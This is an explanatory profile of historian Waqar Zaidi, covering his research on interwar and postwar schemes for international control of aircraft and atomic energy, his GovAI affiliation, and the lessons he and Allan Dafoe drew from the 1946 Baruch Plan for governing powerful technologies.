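# Waqar Zaidi: historian of technology and internationalism, and AI governance researcher

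## Who is Waqar Zaidi, and how did he come to write about AI?

Waqar H. Zaidi is a historian of technology at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), a private university in Pakistan, where he is an associate professor and chairs the Humanities and Social Sciences Department. He studies the role of technology, especially aircraft and atomic energy, in twentieth-century international relations. His first book, which won a history-of-technology prize in 2022, is about British and American campaigners who, between 1920 and 1950, wanted to transfer control of both technologies from national governments to an international organisation.

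People who work on AI mostly know Zaidi for his work on one episode in that history, the Baruch Plan, a failed US proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. *International control of powerful technology*, a working paper on the plan (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), starts from the problem governments faced at the time, which was how far they could prevent destructive uses of the new technology, and a dangerous arms race, while still sharing its benefits widely. GovAI, the research organisation that issued the paper, has a similar question on its agenda about what international coordination can do to reduce the risks from AI. The two technologies may turn out to be a poor match, but anyone who wants to make the comparison, or to attack it, needs a detailed account of what happened in the 1940s, which a historian can provide.

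Most of the campaigners in Zaidi's work were liberal internationalists, who believed that peace depends on cooperation between states through law, trade and international organisations. *World police for world peace* (2009), a paper on British ideas about air power between the wars, describes a growing conviction among liberal internationalists that preventing another war like the First World War would take new institutions. The League of Nations, which began work in 1920, was the first such institution on a world scale. Its members promised to settle their disputes peacefully and to act together against an aggressor, but the League had no armed forces of its own and the United States never joined. The United Nations replaced it in 1945, with a Security Council where five great powers each hold a veto.

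Zaidi is interested in what these people thought about machines. In *Technological Internationalism*, a short piece for his publisher's blog, Zaidi (2021) explains that they hoped to secure peace by both controlling and using the technologies that were making war worse.

### Physics, then history

Zaidi took his first degree in physics at Oxford. He then studied the history of science, technology and medicine at Imperial College London, where he completed an MSc in 2004 and a PhD, apparently in 2008. *Waqar H. Zaidi*, the Institute for Advanced Study's record of him as a former member, dates the PhD to 2009, perhaps because Imperial awarded the degree the year after he finished his thesis.

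The thesis, *Technology and the Reconstruction of International Relations*, dealt with liberal internationalist proposals for aviation and atomic energy in Britain, the United States and France from 1920 to 1950. Zaidi's 2021 book, *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, covers nearly the same subject, though its title no longer mentions France and it concentrates on the British and the Americans. David Edgerton, a historian of modern Britain and of technology, supervised the thesis. Zaidi thanks him in the book as the most important intellectual influence of his career, and as perhaps the person who read the most drafts.

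Zaidi's first journal article, "The Janus-face of Techno-nationalism: Barnes Wallis and the 'Strength of England'", appeared in *Technology and Culture* in 2008. It is about the British engineer who designed the bouncing bomb that the Royal Air Force dropped on German dams in 1943, not about international control. Techno-nationalism has more than one meaning. In *When Missions Fail*, a study of high-technology projects in post-war Britain, Kelsey (2023) uses the word for the idea that national security and prosperity come from being at the technological frontier, and thinks this idea is dominant again today. In *The Shock of the Old*, Edgerton (2008) also applies it to claims that one country is better suited than others to a technological age. He sees a related rivalry, to some extent, between the great science museums of London, Munich and Washington. He thinks the stress on national inventiveness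 leads people to discuss nations and technology mainly in terms of invention.

So Zaidi was working on two opposed ways of thinking about advanced machines in the same years. The article is about an engineer and the strength of that engineer's nation, while the thesis is about people who wanted nations to hand over their most powerful aircraft.

The thesis took more than ten years to become a book, but much of the material was in print well before then. In 2011 Zaidi published two journal articles and an essay in an edited volume that together contain earlier versions or elements of six of the book's seven chapters. The sixth chapter, on the United States and the international control of atomic energy, is the only one for which Zaidi acknowledges no earlier publication. It is also the closest to the working paper with Dafoe, which appeared in the same year as the book.

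Zaidi's archival research for the book drew on British and American government records. He also used the papers of Lord Davies, a Welsh peer who campaigned for an international police force, and those of the associations that atomic scientists formed in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the wartime bomb project had enriched its uranium. This mix of sources suits his subject because many of the schemes began with private campaigners and only some reached a government.

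### Lahore and the history of civil aviation

LUMS appointed Zaidi as an assistant professor in 2013 and made him an associate professor in 2019, according to the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton. He teaches undergraduate courses at LUMS in global and European history and in the history of science and technology. For 2020–21 he held two American fellowships, both listed on his Cambridge University Press author page. He was a member of the Institute's School of Social Science and held the Verville Fellowship at the Smithsonian National Air and Space Museum in Washington.

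At Princeton, Zaidi worked on a new project, which the Institute for Advanced Study's *Current Scholars 2020-21* describes as a study of civil aviation, the Cold War and "developmentalism" in West Asia after the Second World War. Developmentalism is, roughly, the belief that poorer countries can and should modernise through deliberate economic development, often with foreign help. Zaidi wanted to find out how the global system of civil aviation grew out of the politics and economics of the early Cold War.

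Two of his articles are in the same field. A 2019 article covers Pakistani civil aviation and US aid to Pakistan between 1950 and 1961. It appeared in the journal of the Research Institute for the History of Global Arms Transfer at Meiji University in Japan, where Zaidi is a research collaborator, and a Japanese translation followed in 2020. A 2024 article covers US aid for Thai civil aviation between 1947 and 1959. It appeared in a special issue on civil aviation in the Global South that he and Marie Huber edited for *The Journal of Transport History*.

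These articles begin at about the point where the book ends. The book describes campaigners who wanted airlines to belong to an international body that would bind the world together through trade and travel, which did not happen. The articles look at individual countries, and the outside power is the United States, which had its own side to support in the Cold War. The aid studies deal with aviation as states actually built it, so Zaidi is not only a specialist in failed schemes of world government, as his work on the Baruch Plan alone might suggest.

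He has also written about scientists who try to influence foreign policy. One article examines the claims to expertise on international relations that atomic scientists made between 1945 and 1947. Another, from 2023, is about the early Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss nuclear weapons, and about Cyrus Eaton, the industrialist who paid for the first one. Although these articles are about physicists and the bomb, their relevance to AI is fairly obvious, since some of the people who build AI systems also advise governments on how to handle them.

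According to his LUMS staff profile, *Dr. Waqar Zaidi*, he is a vice president of an international historical commission on science, technology and diplomacy and sits on the editorial board of *The Journal of Transport History*. He also belongs to the Centre for the Study of Internationalism at Birkbeck, University of London.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI

Zaidi came to AI through the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which researches AI policy, advises governments and companies, and trains people to work in the field. Allan Dafoe founded it in 2018, when he was an associate professor in the international politics of AI at Oxford. It began as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on humanity's long-term prospects. GovAI traces its origins to two earlier groups, one started at Yale in 2016 and the other at Oxford in 2017, which is presumably why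 its director wrote at the start of 2026 that it was ten years old.

Zaidi was connected with the group before the working paper came out. Birkbeck's short biography, *Waqar Zaidi*, already lists him as a research affiliate of the "Governance of A.I. Program" at Oxford, with AI and arms control among his research interests. The biography must date from 2019 or 2020, because it describes him as an associate professor and his book as forthcoming. In the book's acknowledgements, Zaidi thanks four people at the centre: Dafoe, Jeffrey Ding, Carrick Flynn and Jade Leung. It is unclear how they first came into contact, but Zaidi and Dafoe had a common interest. Dafoe worked on the international politics of a new technology, and Zaidi had by then spent well over ten years studying earlier attempts to bring new technologies under international control.

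When the working paper appeared in 2021, GovAI was still part of the Future of Humanity Institute. It then left the university and relaunched as a nonprofit, a step GovAI dates to 2021, but its office stayed in Oxford, in the same building as the Institute. GovAI did not immediately become a separate legal body. In its relaunch announcement, it thanked the Centre for Effective Altruism for temporary fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity takes legal responsibility for a project that is not yet a charity itself. GovAI's *Conflict of Interest*, a policy page from this interim period, names the sponsor as Effective Ventures. The sponsor's trustees had formal authority over GovAI, although GovAI ran its own affairs.

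GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 2025 as the organisation's first full year of independence, so the sponsorship would have ended in 2024 or at the very beginning of 2025. The Future of Humanity Institute had meanwhile closed. Sandberg (2024) calls his final report on it, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an epitaph. GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to London in April 2025 and is now an American nonprofit with a British subsidiary. It had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025 and spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as in 2024.

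GovAI's research has moved some way from the kind Zaidi does. It now concentrates on security threats from general-purpose AI systems. The main workstreams it reports for 2025 include risk management at AI companies, models of how people might misuse AI, the economics of AI and US policy. International governance was not among them, though it remains one of GovAI's research questions and one staff member leads on it.

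GovAI does not define "affiliate" where it uses the word, but the position does not seem to be a job. The relaunch announcement lists a core team with titles and duties and, separately, a "broader affiliate community" of eighteen people, including Zaidi. While planning the relaunch, GovAI's staff expected most of their collaborators to have employers elsewhere and to work without close supervision. The only explicit obligation is that affiliates, like staff, stay out of decisions in which they have a moderate or strong conflict of interest.

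Zaidi's affiliation with GovAI has probably lapsed without the older biographies being updated. His page on GovAI's site gave his title as "Affiliate" in June 2026, but the biography there still placed him at Princeton, which he had left several years earlier. GovAI's *Team* page did not list him among the affiliates on 26 November 2026, though it did list Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, and Leung, now at the UK's AI Security Institute. LUMS still describes him as a research affiliate of GovAI and places GovAI in Oxford.

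Zaidi has published very little on AI. LUMS names AI among his current research interests, but its list of his publications, which runs to 2025, includes only one item on the subject, the working paper with Dafoe. No later article, talk or interview by him about AI has been found. Even the working paper is largely a history of the years from 1944 to 1951, from which Zaidi and Dafoe draw lessons for governing powerful technologies in general.

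## What did he find about plans to put aircraft and atomic energy under international control?

In February 1963, a few months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, David Lilienthal rejected much of what he had once believed about the atomic bomb in a series of lectures at Princeton University. Lilienthal had been the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission and had helped to shape American policy on the bomb in the late 1940s. He now thought he and his colleagues had followed a "myth". Because the bomb was so new and destructive, they had assumed the answer to it must be just as sweeping, and he said their obsession "drove us to seek a Grand Solution". This was international control, which meant transferring atomic research, factories, raw materials and bombs from national governments to the United Nations.

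Zaidi begins *Technological Internationalism and World Order* with these lectures because Lilienthal admitted in them that diplomacy had failed and that the experts had been wrong about what atomic energy would become. Lilienthal had realised that their view of it depended on their ideas about society and world politics. The book is about such views and the plans people built on them. Zaidi finds many competing proposals rather than the single solution Lilienthal remembered, and they changed with the balance of power between states and with domestic lobbying and election-year politics. He also starts the story much earlier, in the 1920s, when the aeroplane seemed to require a new world order.

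Zaidi calls the outlook behind these proposals "technological internationalism", the belief that powerful machines both require a new world organisation and make one possible. Its supporters wanted an international body, staffed by experts, to own or regulate aircraft and atomic energy and use them to keep the peace. They did not try to ban either technology.

### Why the League would need airliners

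The idea grew out of British debates about disarmament. In *Controlling Scientific War* (2021), the book's chapter on the 1920s, Zaidi follows the campaigners Philip Noel Baker, an international relations scholar, and David Davies, later Lord Davies. Both came to see weapons as products of modern science, and disarmament as a technical job that needed experts and a strong international organisation to police it. Aircraft seemed suited to this policing because Britain already appeared to be controlling large parts of its empire cheaply from the air.

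The plans for aircraft peaked around the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932. In the typical scheme, as Zaidi summarises it, governments would hand over their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations and keep only light aircraft. The League would create its own airline, and an air force to enforce international law and arms agreements.

The scheme included airliners because of convertibility, the claim that a country can turn civil aircraft into bombers. If every country scrapped its air force but kept its airlines, the one with the most airliners could quickly have the most bombers. P. R. C. Groves, a retired brigadier-general who had represented Britain on aviation questions at Geneva, pointed out the danger in 1922, when British airlines were few and weak beside their Continental rivals. A ban on military aircraft alone might therefore have left Britain worse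 off. Zaidi describes in his chapter on the 1930s, *The Shape of Things to Come* (2021), how internationalists used convertibility to argue for control of both civil and military aviation.

The historian Brett Holman describes several of the schemes in *World police for world peace*. In 1934 Noel Baker proposed a European air police of about a thousand aircraft, whose crews would owe allegiance only to the League. He estimated that it would cost no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what European states were spending on their air forces. Its bases would be in smaller countries, where no powerful government could seize them, and detachments across Europe would watch for airlines converting their aircraft to military use.

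Noel Baker wanted this force to have fighters but no bombers. He thought fighters could do little against proper bombers, but he expected converted airliners to be much easier targets. His plan therefore required airliners to be dangerous enough to justify watching every airline in Europe, yet poor enough as bombers for a modest force to stop them. If this failed and an aggressor kept bombing after every warning, he thought the League would probably mobilise the rest of the world's civil aircraft to bomb the aggressor's cities.

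The journalist Jonathan Griffin published another plan in 1935, which dealt mainly with the airlines. A single corporation, World Airways, would own all the aircraft and aerodromes and would take no more than a tenth of its staff from any one country. It would sell shares to the public through post offices. Because it could not insure its property against war, the planners hoped that ordinary shareholders would have a financial reason to oppose wars anywhere. If war came anyway, a two-thirds majority of the participating states that were not at war could send the airliners against the aggressor. This was possible because airliners could be converted to military use, which was also the reason for taking them away from nations.

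The obvious objection was sovereignty. J. M. Spaight, a lawyer at the British Air Ministry, believed no nation would let the League decide questions of war and peace. By 1937 it was also clear that Germany and Italy would not join. L. E. O. Charlton, a former air commodore and one of the loudest supporters of an international air force, concluded it would need about 3,000 aircraft, a third more than the largest national air force had. Soon after the Munich agreement of 1938, he decided there was no time left and called for Britain to rearm faster.

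### From Geneva to the UN Charter

The Second World War revived interest in the idea. In *Air Power for a United Nations* (2021), Zaidi describes an odd coalition in favour of a post-war international air force. Its American supporters included believers in international law and a lobby that wanted to find peacetime work for the greatly expanded aviation industry. British supporters hoped that Britain and the United States would police the world together and that Britain would have influence over an integrated Europe.

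National interests were even clearer in the plans for civil aviation, the subject of Zaidi's chapter *Wings for Peace* (2021). British internationalists wanted a powerful international organisation to run post-war aviation, partly to protect British airlines and stop American ones from spreading around the world. Most American internationalists agreed with their government and industry that aviation was global by nature and so needed as little regulation as possible. Both groups said the aeroplane would bring the world together, but each favoured the policy that suited its own country's airlines. Governments met at Chicago in 1944 to discuss the subject, but this did not lead to the common ownership that campaigners had wanted in the 1930s.

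Zaidi writes that the great powers included an international air force in the blueprint for the UN they drafted at the 1944 Dumbarton Oaks Conference, and that it remains in Article 45 of the UN Charter today. How much of the idea survived is open to argument, because Article 45 asks member states to hold national air force contingents ready for combined action, which is much less than Noel Baker's single corps with no national loyalties. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025), a review essay that covers Zaidi's book, describes the outcome as a compromise. Enthusiasm for a truly international force had faded by the time of the conference. The Soviet delegation raised the idea, but the delegates settled on national contingents, which members would provide under special agreements with the Security Council. No member has ever concluded such an agreement.

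### From the aeroplane to the bomb

After the atomic bombings of August 1945, internationalists sought to organise the world around the new technology. Zaidi's first main claim is that they drew on ideas they already had, and that earlier thinking about aeroplanes and bombing laid the foundation for the plans of the late 1940s. Historians had usually treated the campaign for international control of atomic energy as something new, provoked by the bomb and led by scientists.

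The best evidence for continuity comes from Britain, where some of the same organisations worked for international control before and after the bomb. In *A Blessing in Disguise* (2021), Zaidi argues that older liberal internationalist bodies did more to spread the proposals than the scientists' associations did. One of these older bodies was the New Commonwealth Society, which Davies had founded in 1932 to campaign for an international police force.

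Zaidi also likens the international air bureau in the earlier plans to the atomic commission in the later ones. Experts would run each body, track materials and know-how, and stop states from developing the technology illegally, by force if necessary. As Musto (2020) recounts in *Atoms for Police*, the American politician Harold Stassen publicly suggested in 1945 that the UN should have an air force with nuclear weapons to control the bomb and stop its spread. The Truman administration rejected the idea, partly because it threatened the American atomic monopoly.

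Similarities between the plans are weaker evidence than shared membership, because similar problems can lead people to similar plans. Aviation and atomic energy both had peaceful uses that were hard to separate from military ones, so someone who had never heard of the air police might still have proposed international ownership of uranium. The claim also seems harder to establish for the United States, where the scientists who had built the bomb were new to the debate and prominent in it.

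In *A Battle for Atomic Internationalism* (2021), Zaidi describes the American debate mostly as a rivalry between groups that each wanted the public and the government to adopt its own scheme. The atomic scientists competed with the World Federalists, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the United Nations Association. He treats the two official plans of 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan, as two proposals among several. He thinks the people who wrote them were influenced by each other and by their own ideas about world politics and expertise as much as by the danger of the bomb. This is a useful correction to histories that explain such plans simply as sensible responses to a new danger.

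### Peace by force

Zaidi's second main claim is that the organisations these people wanted were military. Many supporters of the League wanted it, and later the UN, to put down threats to peace with the most powerful weapons available. Zaidi notes that the historian Martin Ceadel, by contrast, classified Britain's League of Nations Union as a branch of the peace movement. Zaidi explains the wish for armed enforcement with David Edgerton's term "liberal militarism", a preference for defending peace with advanced weapons under civilian control instead of mass armies. High-tech weapons would keep casualties down and, liberals hoped, protect democracy at home from the militarism that large armies bring.

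The schemes of the 1930s provide plenty of evidence. Charlton ended a 1937 book with an imaginary war in which the international force bombs Italy's ports and dams until civilians panic and the war ends. Clement Attlee, then deputy leader of the Labour Party, thought the force could also keep order on what he called the borders of civilisation, as the Royal Air Force was already doing in Iraq. Zaidi thinks internationalists more generally hoped to apply the lessons of colonial air policing to Europe. After 1945, some internationalists thought the international police should have atomic bombs.

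Campaigners dealt with the apparent contradiction by calling all this police work. They argued that force approved by an international authority was law enforcement, not war. Some on the left found this absurd at the time. The pacifist Helena Swanwick argued that the force would probably arrive too late to do anything except devastate the aggressor's country, and that the threat of it might tempt an aggressor to strike first. The communist journalist Tom Wintringham thought that only people who lived in a comfortable suburb could assume the police would be kind.

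"Militarism" fits some of these people better than others. Charlton was willing to bomb civilians, while Noel Baker wanted to restrict the air police to defence. Philip Mumford, another former RAF officer, accepted attacks on military targets but not on civilians. Noel Baker's plan still included bombing cities with airliners as a last resort. Zaidi is right that even people who disliked force made it part of their plans.

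### Fear of bombers or enthusiasm for aircraft?

In *World police for world peace*, a 2009 draft of an article whose final version appeared in *War in History* in 2010, Holman argues that so many people in Britain supported an international air force because two ideas came together after the First World War. One was the old liberal belief that international law could prevent war. The other was the theory of the knock-out blow, which held that a sudden attack by hundreds or thousands of bombers could destroy civilian morale and defeat Britain within days or weeks. He also argues that support rose and fell with these ideas.

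Zaidi argues that the proposals were partly a response to German aviation and the fear of bombing, but also came from national enthusiasm for aviation and pride in Britain's strength in the air and in science.

Some of the evidence clearly favours Holman. In a speech in November 1932, Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, warned that "the bomber will always get through". He showed no enthusiasm for aircraft, and spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing air forces and putting civil aviation under international control. The idea's decline in the late 1930s is harder to explain by fear, because the danger of bombing was growing. Holman can explain it only through the other half of his theory, the collapse of confidence in international cooperation.

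The wartime revival fits Zaidi's account better. Support returned when the Allies were winning and dominated the air. It was strong enough in the United States to produce serious plans, although Americans had much less reason than Londoners to fear bombers. Holman himself connects the revival first with approaching victory and the obvious importance of aircraft, and only then with the new fears that German V-weapons and the atomic bomb created.

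Holman and Zaidi disagree less than this contrast suggests. Holman's campaigners also believed that aircraft could preserve peace, and Zaidi does not deny that they were afraid. The difference matters mostly for explaining why the plans were so ambitious. Fear can explain why people wanted protection from bombers, but wanting a world airline as well required some faith in the aeroplane.

### Scientists as experts on world politics

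If machines were transforming international relations, people who understood machines could claim to understand international relations too. Zaidi's article "Natural Scientists as Political Experts" is about the atomic scientists who made this claim after the war. In the book he places them alongside political scientists and specialists in international relations, who were also presenting themselves as experts with scientific solutions and had done so since the time when an international air police was being proposed.

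His article *The Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961* is about a dispute over who should attend the early Pugwash conferences. Eaton, a steel and railroad magnate, had begun inviting intellectuals to his property at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1955. He saw the scientists' meeting of July 1957 as one in a longer series of gatherings, and thought that writers, scholars and business leaders had as much to offer as physicists. The scientists' leaders wanted to keep the conferences scientific and to issue low-key statements on a narrow range of technical and political questions.

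Eaton made this difficult by publicly attacking American foreign policy. In a 1958 television interview he compared the FBI to the Gestapo, and conservative American commentators attacked both him and the scientists' conferences. The conference leaders gradually distanced themselves from Eaton, who paid in full for only the first three meetings. They also wrote an official history that described him as merely providing money and practical help. Historians have tended to dismiss him as naive and too uncritical of the Soviet Union, but Zaidi, who used both sides' papers, argues that Eaton was sincere and shared the scientists' wish to bridge political divides. The scientists had partly created their own reputation for standing above politics.

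### The prize and the reception of the book

The book shared the 2022 Turriano Prize of ICOHTEC, the International Committee for the History of Technology, with Sébastien Pautet's thesis on France and Chinese technical knowledge in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The sponsor, Fundación Juanelo Turriano, describes it in *Turriano-ICOHTEC Prize* (2022) as a prize for young historians, and the judges consider doctoral theses alongside books, so LUMS is not quite accurate in calling it an award for the best book in the field. According to ICOHTEC (2022), only 12 entries were eligible that year, about a third of the usual number, which the jury attributed to the pandemic.

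The jury praised the book's primary sources and analysis, and thought it rare for an early-career historian to contribute so skilfully to the histories of both technology and international relations. It also called the book the study of a failure central to the continuing problem of how to control dangerous technologies internationally while respecting different countries' interests.

Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, reviewed the book together with two others that draw on history for help with AI. He values it for what the failed plans reveal about the politics of their time, but complains mildly that Zaidi's focus is narrow. Artificial intelligence comes up only once, on the last page, where Zaidi writes that it offers economic growth, arms races and possibly human extinction, as aviation and atomic energy did. Chesterman also notes that none of the three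 books presents international law or institutions as the main way to regulate new technologies. He reads the book as an international lawyer interested in AI, and does not test Zaidi's claim that ideas about the aeroplane shaped the response to the bomb.

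## What lessons did Zaidi and Dafoe draw from the Baruch Plan?

In their March 2021 working paper, Zaidi and Dafoe asked whether people in power, faced with a technology that could destroy civilisation, would set aside narrow interests and cooperate to control it. The paper covers events up to 1951, but most of its evidence comes from 1945 and 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb and some of its officials seriously considered giving it up.

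Unlike Zaidi's book, the paper relies mainly on other historians' work, especially Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that they give the Soviet side less attention because historians have written less about it. They also warn that atomic energy is in many ways a poor guide to AI.

### Three plans for controlling the bomb

The most detailed plan came from five State Department consultants led by David Lilienthal, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, explained why they had given up on the obvious idea, a treaty banning atomic weapons with inspectors to enforce it. Making fuel for power stations involves much the same work as making explosives for bombs, so inspectors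 would have to judge what each country intended. A single large enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, and few good scientists would want such a dreary job. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the science, and its inspectors might not recognise a new kind of factory.

The consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, so if anyone else opened a mine, that alone would be a warning.

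President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the UNAEC, and Baruch took this report as his starting point. He presented his version on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan that began with disarmament.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
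|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The Authority owns or leases uranium and thorium deposits and runs all dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages dangerous activities, with more room for private mining and refining | No international ownership |
| Inspection | Surveys for ore, and light inspection of the safer work left to states | Much the same, with guaranteed access for the Authority's staff | A UN committee checks that states keep the agreement |
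| Punishment | No set penalties; violations give other states warning and time to act | "Immediate, swift, and sure" penalties | Each state punishes violations under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not settled | No veto to protect violators | Veto remains |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up late in the process, with no date | The United States gives them up once the control system works | States destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |

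Zaidi and Dafoe write that the punishments in Baruch's plan included the possibility of atomic attack. But in his speech, Baruch left the penalties to the negotiators and suggested trying individuals, as the Allies were doing at Nuremberg.

Baruch fought hardest over the Security Council veto, which Zaidi and Dafoe consider strategically irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Council's permission. Several Americans pointed this out at the time, including Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce. But Baruch had told the public that the veto issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

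The UNAEC held the final vote at the end of December 1946, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place the vote in the Security Council, which had only eleven members, while the UNAEC had twelve because Canada also belonged to it. The commission was approving a report to the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the Soviet abstention amounted to a refusal. According to OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Department of Energy history, the Soviet Union objected that the proposal did not prohibit the bomb.

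### Who goes first?

Any agreement had to come into force in stages, and each stage would help one side more than the other. Zaidi and Dafoe treat this as a structural obstacle that better diplomacy would not have removed.

Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, drew up the first staged plan in November 1945. Countries would first share basic science, then accept inspection while gradually exchanging practical knowledge. In the final stage, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. The State Department's version allowed a later stage to begin before an earlier one was complete. Secretary of State James Byrnes left key passages on stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow that December. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put them back.

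Under the American plans of 1946, the United States would first give the UNAEC enough theory to understand the proposal. The committee that supervised Lilienthal's consultants thought this might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. Once the Authority existed, it would survey the world's uranium and thorium, and the Soviet Union would have to admit foreign geologists. The Authority would then take over production plants, and the United States would explain how they worked. The United States would hand over its bombs, and the knowledge of how to build them, last. It could keep making more until a date that neither plan specified.

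If the United States had stopped after the survey, it would still have had its bombs, factories and engineers, and it would have known where the Soviet uranium was. The Soviet Union would have gained some theoretical knowledge, and could not have taken back what the geologists had learned. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Wallace made the same criticism in 1946. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

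Zaidi and Dafoe describe this first step as a survey of Soviet resources, but Baruch proposed surveying the whole world's supplies. The United States also had something to hide, because it was secretly trying to monopolise the best uranium. The obligation was equal on paper, but only the United States would have had bombs afterwards. Barnard and colleagues had already put raw materials first in their report, which has a reputation as the generous plan. Much like Baruch's proposal, it left the United States with an advantage if the plan broke down midway. In that case, they assured American readers, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

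The Gromyko Plan had the opposite fault. Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory retrospective, that the United States could not accept immediate disarmament without a robust way to check that others were not secretly building bombs.

A neutral referee might have helped, but there was none that both sides trusted. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* lists a treaty term that would have let the commission decide when each stage was complete. The Soviet Union had lost a vote in the commission by ten to two in November. D. V. Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international control body to be American in practice.

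### Inspection as reassurance and as threat

The other structural obstacle is a trade-off between transparency and security, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have analysed. Inspectors must see enough to convince one country that another is not secretly arming, but inspections that thorough may also show the first country where to attack.

Both dangers were real in 1946. The United States knew so little about the Soviet programme that the first Soviet test surprised most of its intelligence and military planners, who also had great difficulty choosing targets for their bombers. A map of Soviet mines and reactors would have solved both problems. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet territory, and openness might have threatened his regime as well as the nuclear programme. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied the United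 States without looking like a threat to the Soviet Union's existence.

International ownership was partly meant to get around this, since an Authority that ran the mines would need fewer inspectors. But it would still have had the right to send geologists back into any region. The negotiators of 1946 could not escape the trade-off, partly because they lacked the tools to monitor nuclear activity from a distance. It eased only later, when satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling made this possible, as Summerscales notes.

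### Support that did not last

Zaidi and Dafoe's first lesson is that international control became official American policy despite having so much against it. The recent war, the creation of the United Nations and fear of the bomb made people willing to consider schemes that would normally have looked naive. Some supporters were realists, who understand international relations in terms of power and national interest. Their backing mattered because they often held high office, but it was weak.

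Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, changed his mind several times in a year. In December 1944 he wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise at home in return for atomic information. By July 1945 he wanted to force it to liberalise before any cooperation. In September he dropped the demand and proposed a simple covenant under which the Soviet Union would not build a bomb and the West would not use its own. Byrnes was a hawk until he found that the bomb did not help him in negotiations. When he set up the committee that produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, he was also trying to keep atomic policy inside his department.

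Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, but soon regretted the choice. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. He and his advisers thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer. They preferred no agreement to a more generous one, because they expected the country to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades.

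Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking for officials who are about to leave office, since they can gain a legacy at little personal risk. The evidence for this is weak because, although Stimson presented his September proposal just before he retired, Byrnes, their other example, remained Secretary of State until January 1947. Their advice to build broad coalitions has better support. Byrnes shut powerful congressmen out of his diplomacy in late 1945 and they undermined it, while the Acheson-Lilienthal Report benefited from the support of diplomats, scientists and a prominent New Deal liberal.

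The public pushed policy both towards international control and away from it. Domestic pressure led Truman to commit himself to international control in late 1945, before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. A few months later, news of a Soviet spy ring turned opinion towards secrecy and military control, and Truman followed. In polls from September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. In October only 17% supported control through the Security Council, but 67% wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs. People seem to have preferred a promise to a system for enforcing it, whereas Lilienthal's consultants thought a promise alone was worthless.

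### What the scientists could and could not do

Oppenheimer taught the other consultants about atomic energy and drafted most of their report. Zaidi and Dafoe want experts to have a central role in such work, but they also use the report as a warning against relying on technical fixes.

The consultants wanted to leave some power reactors in national hands. They hoped to make this safe by "denaturing" the fuel, which meant mixing in another isotope of the same element to spoil it as an explosive. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate isotopes, but the consultants admitted that a country could build special plants to do so. Twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, soon clarified the limits of denaturing in a statement printed in a State Department press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They estimated that building such plants and processing enough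 material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. If a country might already have the plants, it would be unwise to count on even a year's warning.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the reliance on denaturing misguided, and think people could plausibly have seen this at the time. They are right that it was misguided but may overstate how much depended on denaturing. The Authority would have owned the mines and the most dangerous plants with or without it. Without denaturing, the Authority would also have had to run more of the power industry, which would have made it harder to win support for the plan.

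The scientists were less good at politics. The spy scandal of February 1946 and Baruch's appointment in March caught them unprepared. They were also putting much of their energy into a domestic fight over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. The diplomat George Kennan reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that experts may contribute more by learning how politics works and finding allies than by doing slightly more research.

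### Groves and the twenty-year monopoly

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, is the paper's main example of how secrecy distorts judgement. From November 1945 he usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. Bush and the chemist James Conant had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules stifled the people who disagreed with Groves.

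His estimate assumed that the United States and its allies could control nearly all the high-grade uranium ore, and that Soviet industry could not quick​ly make use of anything poorer. He did not explain this reasoning because the effort to buy up the ore was secret, so few people could challenge it. They knew only that he had seen more secret information than they had. Truman believed him, and the expectation of a long monopoly probably made an agreement seem less urgent.

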